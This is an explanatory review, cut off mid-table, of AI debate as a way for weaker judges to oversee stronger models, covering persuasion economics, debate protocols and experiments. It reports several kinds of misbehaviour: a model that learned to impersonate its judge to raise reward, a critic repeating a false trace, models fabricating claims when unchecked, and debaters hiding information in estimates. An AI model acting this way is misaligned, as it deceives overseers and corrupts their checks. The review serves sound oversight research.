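# When competition between AI systems brings out the truth and when it rewards deception

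## How rivals can inform a judge, and four features that matter

In AI safety research, a debate is a contest in which two AI systems argue before a judge, who picks the winner. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and is usually less capable at the task than the debaters (a *weaker judge*). Researchers study debate because AI systems increasingly produce work that their overseers cannot easily check, and a rival that gains from finding a mistake might do some of the checking. Courts, scientific journals and markets have long relied on rivals in a similar way.

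*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports on many contests between two AI systems over whether a computer program is correct. The proposer writes a program to solve a competition problem, and the critic reads it and declares it right or wrong. Weaker AI judges read the problem, the program and the arguments, but do not run the code. In one contest, the program was correct and passed all ten of its tests, but the critic declared it wrong. As evidence, the critic gave a step-by-step trace of the program on one of the problem's own examples, ending in the output −1 where the right answer was 3. The trace left out a line that lowers a counter at the end of each pass through a loop. The proposer pointed this out, but the critic repeated the same trace.

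A judge that redoes the trace with the missing line included will side with the proposer. But if the judge only compares how the speeches sound, it has little basis for choosing, because both are confident and detailed. The same exchange could therefore inform one judge and mislead another, and the question is when the correct side wins.

Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for one answer with no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in the position of a consultancy's judge. How good debate looks in the comparison depends on how researchers set up the consultancy. Some experiments assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look bad for a reason largely unrelated to the missing opponent. Elasky and colleagues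 instead let the consultant defend the answer it had produced itself.

### Four features of a contest

*Judge competence* is how well the judge can tell true claims from false ones. It depends partly on skill at the task itself, where the gap between judge and contestants varies a lot. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of a set of abstract visual puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. In another pairing, the contestant solved about 68% of a set of programming problems and the judge about 59%. Competence also depends on skill at handling the parties, which means checking their claims instead of just summarising them, and considering why they mention some things and leave out others.

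*Verification cost* is the time, money or computation needed to check whether a claim is true. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) builds this cost into a game between language models. One model plays a job applicant, an insurance claimant or a used-car seller and describes 12 or 24 attributes, half of them checkable. A second model plays the judge and must guess the true attributes. It loses points for each wrong guess and each check, and it is limited to two to four checks in the smaller version of the game and three to eight in the larger one. It therefore has to decide which claims are suspicious enough to check.

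*Rebuttal* is a turn in which one side answers what the other has said, before the judge decides. The proposer's remark about the missing line was a rebuttal. A good rebuttal can make checking much less work, since the judge can look at one line rather than the whole program. But more turns may not always help. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, note that when parties speak in sequence, each may withhold something it would like the judge to know, because revealing it would prompt the other side to reveal something worse.

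In a *zero-sum contest*, whatever one side gains the other loses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a rule of this type for debates over mathematics problems. The judge model votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. The solver's score is *r*, the fraction of votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight give 0.75 and 0.25. (The scores add up to one rather than zero, which makes no strategic difference.) In the program contest above, Elasky and colleagues instead let both sides win when the program was right and the critic agreed, and also allowed both to lose. The difference between the rules matters most when the work contains no error. Under the zero-sum rule, a critic that admits the work is correct gets nothing if the judge believes it, while a critic that can share the win has a reason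 to concede.

### Evidence that a party can hide but not fake

The economics of persuasion distinguishes two kinds of claim. *Verifiable evidence* can be withheld but not faked. *Cheap talk* is any claim that a party can make freely and the judge cannot check. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) adopts a common definition from Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which a verifiable message is a set of possibilities that includes the true one. If the true value of something is 4, a party may say that it lies between 3 and 10, which is true though vague and self-serving, but may not say that it lies between 6 and 10.

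Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what an informed party can convey by cheap talk to a listener who then acts on it. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour, the informed party in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. If the two want exactly opposite things, the listener doesn't learn even the range. Such talk is then worth no more than babbling, meaning messages unrelated to the truth, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

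Whether a claim is verifiable evidence or cheap talk depends partly on the judge. For example, "This program fails on the input 7" is verifiable evidence if the judge can run the program to check it, but cheap talk if the judge can neither run the program nor trace it by hand.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (discussion paper, 1985; Rand Journal of Economics, 1986), Milgrom and Roberts examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when that information is verifiable. They found that whether it does depends on the judge and on how far apart the parties' interests are.

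Suppose a claimant asks for compensation, and the right award, from 0 to 10, depends on five documents. Before anyone has seen them, the best guess is 5. Each document is equally likely to be favourable, which adds 1, or unfavourable, which subtracts 1. Two are favourable and three are unfavourable, so the right award is 5 + 2 − 3 = 4. The claimant holds all five documents and can hide any of them, but cannot forge or alter them.

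The claimant shows the two favourable documents. A credulous judge, who gives no thought to what is missing, awards 5 + 2 = 7.

A sceptical judge knows that five documents exist, that the claimant has them all, and that the claimant wants a high award. The judge concludes that the three missing documents are unfavourable, because the claimant would have shown any favourable one. Showing it would add a full point, and no sensible judge would credit a hidden document with more than that. The judge therefore takes off 3 and awards 4, which is the correct award.

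The same reasoning takes a few more rounds when documents can be better or worse by degrees, rather than just good or bad. Suppose the claimant instead has a single valuation, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10.

- If silence earned the average, 5, every claimant with a valuation of 6 or more would show it.
- Silence would then mean a valuation from 0 to 5, with an average of 2.5, so claimants with 3, 4 or 5 would show theirs too.
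- That leaves 0, 1 and 2, with an average of 1, and the claimant with a 2 speaks up.
- Silence now means 0 or 1 and earns a half, so the claimant with a 1 does better by showing it.

Only the claimant with a 0 has nothing to gain by speaking, so the judge can read silence as 0. Economists call this unravelling. It ends in *full revelation*, meaning that the judge knows everything relevant that the parties know. This requires only one interested party, so Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition may be unnecessary when the judge is sophisticated and well informed.

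Both conditions do real work. Go back to the five documents, and let the sceptical judge believe that only three exist. This judge counts one as missing and awards 5 + 2 − 1 = 6. Or suppose the claimant may never have received some of the documents. A gap in the file is then only weak evidence of bad news, and an honest claimant with an incomplete file looks the same as a dishonest one with a full file. (A legal burden of proof turns part of this scepticism into a rule, since whatever the party carrying the burden fails to show counts against it.)

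Adding a second party does not help the credulous judge if the newcomer is a co-claimant who will take a share of the award. The two may quarrel bitterly over how to split it, but neither has any reason to produce the three unfavourable documents, so the judge still awards 7. Competition is therefore not generally enough for an unsophisticated or ill-informed judge.

Now suppose the co-claimant is replaced by a respondent who has to pay the award and also holds all five documents. The claimant shows the two favourable ones and the respondent shows the three unfavourable ones. The credulous judge adds them up and gets 4. The judge doesn't need to know how many documents exist or think about anyone's motives, because for each document, one party gains by showing it. Gentzkow and Kamenica state the general result that if, whatever the truth is, some party wants the judge to know it, then full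 revelation is the only equilibrium.

In an intermediate case, the respondent has copies of only two of the unfavourable documents. The credulous judge then arrives at 5 + 2 − 2 = 5. A sceptical judge notices that one document is still missing, infers that the claimant is withholding it, and arrives at 4.

| Who speaks (the right award is 4) | Credulous judge | Sceptical judge who knows of all five documents |
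|---|---|---|
| Claimant alone | 7 | 4 |
| Claimant and co-claimant | 7 | 4 |
| Claimant and respondent, each with all five documents | 4 | 4 |
| Claimant with all five, respondent lacking one unfavourable document | 5 | 4 |

Opposed interests can therefore make up for a judge's lack of knowledge and sophistication, provided that the opponent has access to the facts. Milgrom and Roberts add that in some other settings a judge needs both rivalry and scepticism. Access also matters for rivals in business. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that firms that can disclose only their own product's quality may reveal less when they compete than when they collude.

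Tournaments run by Mahmud and colleagues give a rough measure of how sceptical AI judges are. They measured how far below the average each judge model guessed when a party left out an attribute. In the larger version of the game, the parties left out half or more of the attributes, weighted by importance, and three judge models, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, guessed almost exactly the average for the missing ones. In the smaller version, all five judge models guessed below the average, but only slightly. These guesses are much closer to those of a credulous judge than a sceptical one. They are weaker evidence of naivety than they appear, however, because the game charged parties for every explicit claim, so an honest party also had a reason to leave things out.

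### When a party can forge the documents

Now suppose both sides can forge documents at no cost, and the judge cannot tell them from real ones. The claimant hands over five favourable documents, three of them forged. The respondent hands over five unfavourable ones, two of them forged. The credulous judge adds everything up to get 5 + 5 − 5 = 5. The sceptical judge reasons that each side would have handed over the same pile whatever the truth was, so learns nothing from either and also falls back on 5. Both judges would award 5 even if the right answer were 0 or 10.

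The argument fails when documents can be forged, because it relied on a missing document being bad news, and with forgery no document is ever missing. The respondent can no longer correct the judge with a true document, because it now looks just like a false one. The respondent still has some effect on the credulous judge, who would have awarded 10 to a forging claimant with no opponent. But the respondent's documents only cancel the claimant's, which would have made the award worse in a case that really was worth 10.

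Formal models with two parties give similar results. In *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021), a decision maker chooses between two alternatives after hearing from two informed parties. With verifiable information, there is an equilibrium in which at least one party discloses truthfully whatever the facts are. With cheap talk, no equilibrium gives the decision maker enough information to choose correctly every time, and there is always one in which neither party's messages carry any information. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) explains that adding a rival need not help here because the decision maker can always ignore one of the two, so any outcome possible with one party is still possible with both.

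The negative result does not always hold. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite work by Marco Battaglini showing that when the uncertainty has several dimensions, there is usually an equilibrium in which two parties reveal everything, even through cheap talk. This does not show that the parties will end up in that equilibrium.

Most real lies also cost the liar something. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models one party whose cost of lying grows with the size of the lie, scaled by a number *k*. The party almost always claims more than the truth. The judge expects this and discounts the claim, so a party who reported the plain truth would get less than it deserved. Near the top of the scale, claims cannot be inflated any further, so parties with different true values make the same claims and the judge cannot tell them apart. Claims approach the truth as *k* grows very large.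 As *k* falls towards zero, they become extremely inflated and more of them bunch together. In the compensation case, many demands would then be close to 10, and the judge could learn little from them except that the claimants were not at the bottom of the range.

Language models change their behaviour roughly as these theories predict. Mahmud and colleagues paired xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast as the party with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the judge, and varied only the credibility of claims. When claims were free and unchecked, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. When the judge could see the truth about anything the party chose to disclose, fabrication largely disappeared, and the party instead left out unfavourable attributes. The judge guessed most accurately when disclosed claims were fully checked and least accurately when nothing was checked. These results come from a single pairing in which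 the party had no rival, so they bear on the difference between evidence and cheap talk, not on competition.

### Parties that learn from the verdicts

The claimant and the respondent knew from the start which documents helped their case. AI systems often have to learn what wins, and much of that learning happens through *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. In debate training, the reward comes from the judge's verdict. If the verdicts were always right, a proposer could raise its reward only by being right more often. But real judges make mistakes, and some of those mistakes follow a pattern, such as favoring long answers or an authoritative tone. A model will learn to exploit such a pattern if that is easier than finding the right answer.

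The result is *judge hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors, so that its reward rises without its work becoming more correct. Kenton and colleagues observed this in a model that they trained on mathematics problems with an AI judge and no critic. The model began adding commentary to its solutions that impersonated the judge, and its reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The researchers could see this only because they had the right answers, which they had deliberately kept out of the training. Without such answers, a rising reward looks the same whether the model is getting better at mathematics or at exploiting the judge. A critic can also hack a judge, by persuading it that sound work is faulty.

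Training can also weaken the part of the Milgrom and Roberts argument that relies on a sceptical judge. The sceptical judge in the example interprets silence correctly after working out how the claimant behaves. Kenton and colleagues kept their judge model fixed while the contestants kept changing. A fixed judge can still reason about motives within each case, so it isn't necessarily credulous, but unlike the contestants, it can't learn from past mistakes.

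### The cost of reading everything

The compensation example also assumes that the judge reads every document and weighs each correctly without effort, which is easy to miss when there are only five. Gentzkow and Kamenica state the same assumption for their own model. No party can obscure what others have provided, for example by sending many useless messages, so the worst any party can do to the judge is stay silent.

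In a case with fifty thousand documents, the claimant could hand over the complete file, hiding and forging nothing, with the three unfavourable pages somewhere inside it. This can be worse than withholding them, because a sceptical judge has no omission to draw conclusions from. The respondent can name the three pages, but the claimant can answer with thirty others that supposedly put them in context, and a judge with only an afternoon has to decide which pages to read. Courts, journal editors, shoppers and AI judges all have limited time and attention, so the assumption that a judge can take in everything disclosed may not hold for them. The designers of AI debate assumed that their judge could never read the whole argument, and they needed rules under which it wouldn't have to.

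## AI debate as designed: the rules and the proofs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the rules that most later work on debate starts from. Two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making a fixed number of short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true, useful information. The contest is zero-sum, and each system is trained to win as often as possible. After training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate, since a system that loses whenever it opens with a false answer should have learned to open with a true one.

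Debate depends on the conjecture that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. They want the debaters to be about equally capable, because a much stronger liar may make claims that its opponent can't refute. Using one model for both sides meets this condition. They also want the game to stay zero-sum. They considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but there is no independent test of honesty to base the reward on, so the debaters could settle on lies that sound consistent.

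*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate might go when one system has written a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The author traces the function on that input and gets the right value. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a call to a software library, and says that the library doesn't behave that way. The author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can now check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the program.

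Debates can be this short because the debaters follow a single line of argument. A speaker in a human debating contest loses marks for leaving some of the opponent's points unanswered, but in AI debate refuting one point is enough, and a debater that abandons its line loses. Irving and colleagues give the example of two systems asked where to go on vacation, one of which says Alaska and the other Bali. The first may object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, but if it switches to Hawaii, it has conceded that Bali is better than Alaska.

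### Why one line of argument can be enough

The papers usually call the debaters Alice and Bob. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 64. The right answer is 18, but Alice says 19. The rules require Alice to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob disputes one of the counts, Alice splits that half in the same way, and so on.

| Alice splits | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob disputes |
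|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 and 32–63 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 32–63 |
| 32–47 and 48–63 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 48–63 |
| 48–55 and 56–63 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–51 and 52–55 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–49 and 50–51 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 50–51 |
| 50 and 51 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 51 |

The judge checks whether 51 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 17, and gives Bob the win. Alice could have hidden the extra prime in another part of the range, but she had to put it somewhere, because the two counts in each round must add up to the previous count. The judge only had to add the counts and check one number. The same debate about all the numbers up to 2<sup>1000</sup> would take a thousand rounds, even though nobody could list that many numbers.

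Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model the judge as a computer program limited to polynomial time, so its running time may grow like n² or n³ with the length n of the question, but not like 2ⁿ. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI system proposes a solution for it to check, it can answer those in NP. Each further turn for an opponent can extend the range. When the number of turns may also grow polynomially with n, debate can answer the questions in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it took exponentially long.

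In symbols, Alice's answer to a question q is right when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where H is the judge's verdict. Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), Alice has a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge accepts. The tree of all possible exchanges is far too large to read. But with optimal play the judge needs to see only one path through it, because if Alice's answer is right then Alice has a winning reply to anything Bob might try, and if it is wrong then Bob has one. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves, but can count the score at the end.

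The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half contained the false count, so he must have been able to count the primes in any range. With numbers up to 2<sup>1000</sup>, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2<sup>500</sup> steps. They present the theorem as an analogy rather than a forecast of what trained systems will do.

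### The 2018 experiment with digits

Language models were too weak for real debates in 2018, so the paper's one formal experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its bright pixels, chosen at random. Two debaters saw the whole picture. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels to the judge, which then chose between the two digits.

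| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins if the liar can change its digit | Honest side wins if the liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The large gains appeared only when the liar had to name its digit in advance. That test was still demanding, because the researchers tried all nine false digits on each picture and counted the picture as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The debaters were search programs rather than trained models, and they could query the judge while planning each move.

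The pixels were verifiable evidence, so the experiment doesn't test how a judge handles claims it can't check. It does show that the kind of evidence matters. Successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater couldn't show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

Irving and colleagues also had people play a version with a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. Alice might claim that a certain pixel was green. If that was false, Bob could win by revealing the pixel, so if he didn't, he was in effect admitting that it was true. This gave some credibility to claims that would otherwise have had none. The players found it extremely difficult to lie, though these were informal games and not a controlled test.

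### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems with human debaters and human judges. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. Better rules dealt with many of these tricks. For example, a rule for AI debaters called *cross-examination* counters ambiguity. A copy of a debater is saved when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute.

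One remaining problem was the *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can feasibly locate. Take a number with about 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method can find them in a feasible time. Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. To support this, she divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Only one of these 1,000 claims is false.

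Bob has run the quick test and knows that one claim must be false, but neither Bob nor Alice knows which. (If Bob could reliably pick the range containing the factor, Bob could find the factor by repeating the procedure on smaller and smaller ranges.) Bob has to guess, and 999 times out of 1,000 Bob disputes a true claim and loses. If Bob guesses right, Alice can split that range into a thousand smaller ones. The rules are the same as in the prime-counting debate, and Bob is still honest and right about the main question, but this time Bob can't find the error.

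A judge who trusts any argument that nobody has refuted will reward obfuscation. But if the judge believes Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long argument, even a sound one. Checking claims at random doesn't help much, because a judge who checks 100 of the 1,000 will miss the error in the obfuscated argument nine times out of ten.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, since Bob might convince the judge that failing to find a factor proves little because factors are hard to find. Their physics examples are more worrying. A debater can build an obfuscated argument by repeatedly choosing a plausible subclaim that would be true about half the time even if the main answer were wrong. After many such steps, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support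 the wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano believed they could do this for every physics question they had studied, and the honest arguments were also long and easy to overturn. An expert often knows an answer through concepts and instincts built up over years, and an argument that a layperson could check may be much longer and look nothing like the expert's reasoning.

This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a fairly small set of problems and doesn't show how often trained AI systems would find the same tactic. The theoretical point doesn't depend on those examples. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify.

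### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept that limit and ask how little the judge needs to do within it. In their simplest protocol with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of the argument, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the argument's length.

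Obfuscation fails here because every written step is small enough to check, so Bob can find the bad one by reading. To use the trick with the 600-digit number, Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which would exceed the length limit.

Some steps are matters of opinion. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree that it has such a flaw. If Bob disputes her estimate, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

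The number of ratings depends on a quantity K, which measures how far small shifts in human judgment can move the final answer. If K stays fixed, the number of ratings stays fixed too, however long the argument, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives roughly 20 million human ratings for one disputed step. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this a lot.

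The larger drawback is the amount of writing. In the software example, Alice would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This loses the main advantage of the original proposal, which is that the debaters spell out only the part of the argument they disagree about.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first described in 2025, is meant to defeat obfuscation while keeping debates short. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim that a human can judge directly.

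Suppose Alice instead splits the possible factors of the 600-digit number into only ten ranges. Bob first assigns a probability of zero to Alice's answer that the number is prime. He then says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim is therefore 90% likely to be true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero, which matches Bob's first estimate. The rules reward Alice for exposing a gap between Bob's successive estimates, and so far there is no gap to expose.

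Alice now has to pick a subclaim and bet against Bob's 90%. Suppose Alice says it is too low. If the subclaim is true, Alice gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and if it is false, Alice loses 0.9. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so the average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Betting that the estimate is too high also gains nothing on average. Bob has defended the right answer without knowing where the flaw is, because Alice doesn't know either. Alice receives a small reward at the start if Bob's opening estimate favors her answer, which makes it worthwhile for her to answer truthfully.

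Now suppose the number is prime, so all ten subclaims are true, and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. His opening estimate is as wrong as possible, but he has spread the error across the subclaims, so Alice can gain only 0.1 by betting on any one of them. With a thousand subclaims, she could gain only 0.001.

This is why the protocol needs a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. The ten-range argument fails if any one subclaim fails, so its ρ is 10. The argument that most published studies support a certain drug is more stable if two thirds of them do. The majority would disappear only if at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, didn't support the drug after all. Bob can't deny the conclusion without being wrong by at least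 25 percentage points about some study, so ρ is 4 whether there are 30 studies or 3,000.

An honest prover needs stability to win, but an honest estimator can defeat a false argument without it. If the only available argument for a true answer is too fragile, the protocol rejects it, so the user loses a correct answer but doesn't accept a wrong one. The protocol therefore needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the restriction by saying that people should distrust an argument that combines many fuzzy judgments and fails if any is slightly off. That seems reasonable for reviews of evidence, but it fits mathematics badly because one wrong step can ruin a proof. They suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims.

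The safety guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it allows for some individual failures. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by constructing one with a procedure that requires knowing the right answers, so in practice training would have to find it some other way. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

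*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random to examine further. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion, a single mistake would reverse the majority, so Bob objects. If she says that two thirds of them do, and the conclusion is false, then at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it do not, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding an error when he picks one of those papers at random.

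Suppose each paper's claim splits into 99 further claims, and each of those into 99 more, always with ρ = 4. A full check would cover 99³, or about 970,000, claims. One run of the debate follows a single path and catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64, so 300 runs, each needing one human judgment, catch it about 99% of the time. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and each side's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and getting answers. The stability restriction therefore seems to limit this whole approach, not just one protocol.

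### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort directly. Its measure, *debate query complexity*, is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, across the question and the transcript, to reach the right verdict.

Suppose a circuit of a million simple logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads about 20 bits to learn which gate Bob chose, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million, and three more for that gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. The judge can't do much better, because if the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits in any protocol.

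The main theorem extends this to everything debate can settle in polynomial time, for which the judge needs to read only a constant multiple of log n bits. The paper gives the example of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. That is close to the minimum, and some problems may need several times as many. If the judge's procedure for checking the debate took a circuit of size n³, the formula would give about 63 queries for the same input.

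Either number is tiny compared with the length of the transcript, but the number of bits read is a poor measure of human effort. In the circuit, the judge already knows how every gate should behave, but a person checking one step of an argument about a drug trial may need an hour of background reading to understand it. These results also again assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether the judge could still read so few bits without that assumption.

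### What the proofs assume about the judge

In all of these protocols, the debate ends with a small question for the judge, and the proofs assume the judge answers it correctly. In the later protocols, the judge is a black box that takes in a question and returns an answer, so nothing the debaters say earlier can tire, flatter or confuse it.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that judging a debate can be hard for people. They imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, which narrows to whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is might still see that the logic works, but Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on that. They also worry about belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If both debaters accept a premise that the judge wrongly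 rejects, the honest side may never get to the real disagreement.

Even a judge who rarely makes mistakes can convict an honest Alice. In the example with 300 runs, a single loss convicts her. If the judge gets 1% of the final questions wrong at random, she will lose at least one run about 95% of the time. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer would fix this if their mistakes were independent. The 2023 protocol allows for judges who disagree at random, but leaves open what happens when they are consistently wrong on some set of questions.

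Ensuring a correct verdict also doesn't control what else the judge learns during the debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often choose among many true statements that would all win. They analyse the 2023 protocol for uncertain judgments, in which Alice's probability estimates only have to be approximately right. By shifting each estimate slightly, Alice can convey information about an unrelated matter without hurting its chance of winning, and the amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose an additional check for persistent shifts, which reduces that amount but gives the judge more work.

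Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to handle than random ones, because asking again gives the same wrong answer. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues shows that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, though juries of varied judges may reduce the risk.

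## Debates over hidden texts, code and puzzles: when a weaker judge gains

To study how debate works with imperfect debaters and judges, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge can't reliably work out alone. Their first approach was to hide a text from the judge. The debaters read a short story, and the judge answers a question about it after hearing both sides. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In the experiments below, the debaters were people or existing language models following written instructions, and none were trained to win.

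### Stories the judge hasn't read

The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for either the right answer or a wrong answer to a question about a story, and to support it with up to three short passages from the text. The judges had 90 seconds with the story, which was not enough time to read it. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the passages both writers had picked. Adding the writers' arguments did not clearly help.

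The two arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgment in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. When judges had only a mild incentive to abstain if unsure, they answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and the chosen passages, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

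These null results are narrower than the titles suggest. Adding written arguments to the passages did not help judges, but opposing writers had picked those passages, each to support their own answer, so even the judges who saw no arguments were benefiting from a contest.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judge altogether. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. Each could quote a small part of the story per turn, and the software highlighted any words that really appeared in it. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for more. The judge's score was

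log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1.

Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed 3.5% of the story against 5.8%. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy. Although the consultancy judges were right about three times in four, they would have scored better by assigning 50% to each answer and stopping immediately. The extra rounds lowered their average score by at most about 0.2, and much of the rest of the loss came from being confident when they were wrong.

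A dishonest consultant can win by leaving things out. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, the opponent has the whole story too and can quote that evidence. Debates that ended in a wrong verdict often did so because the honest debater had failed to use good evidence from the story (46% of errors).

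Debaters quoted a little less per round than consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's unquoted claims carry more weight because the judge can see that the opponent did not dispute them. The players in the 2018 photograph game relied on the same inference when Bob chose not to reveal a pixel.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Human judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less, often repeated the same lines, and lied unconvincingly. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

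### Better model debaters, and what quotations do for the judge

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got stronger arguments from their model debaters. In their main setup, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. This time debate helped both human judges and a model judge.

| What the judge had to go on | Model judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
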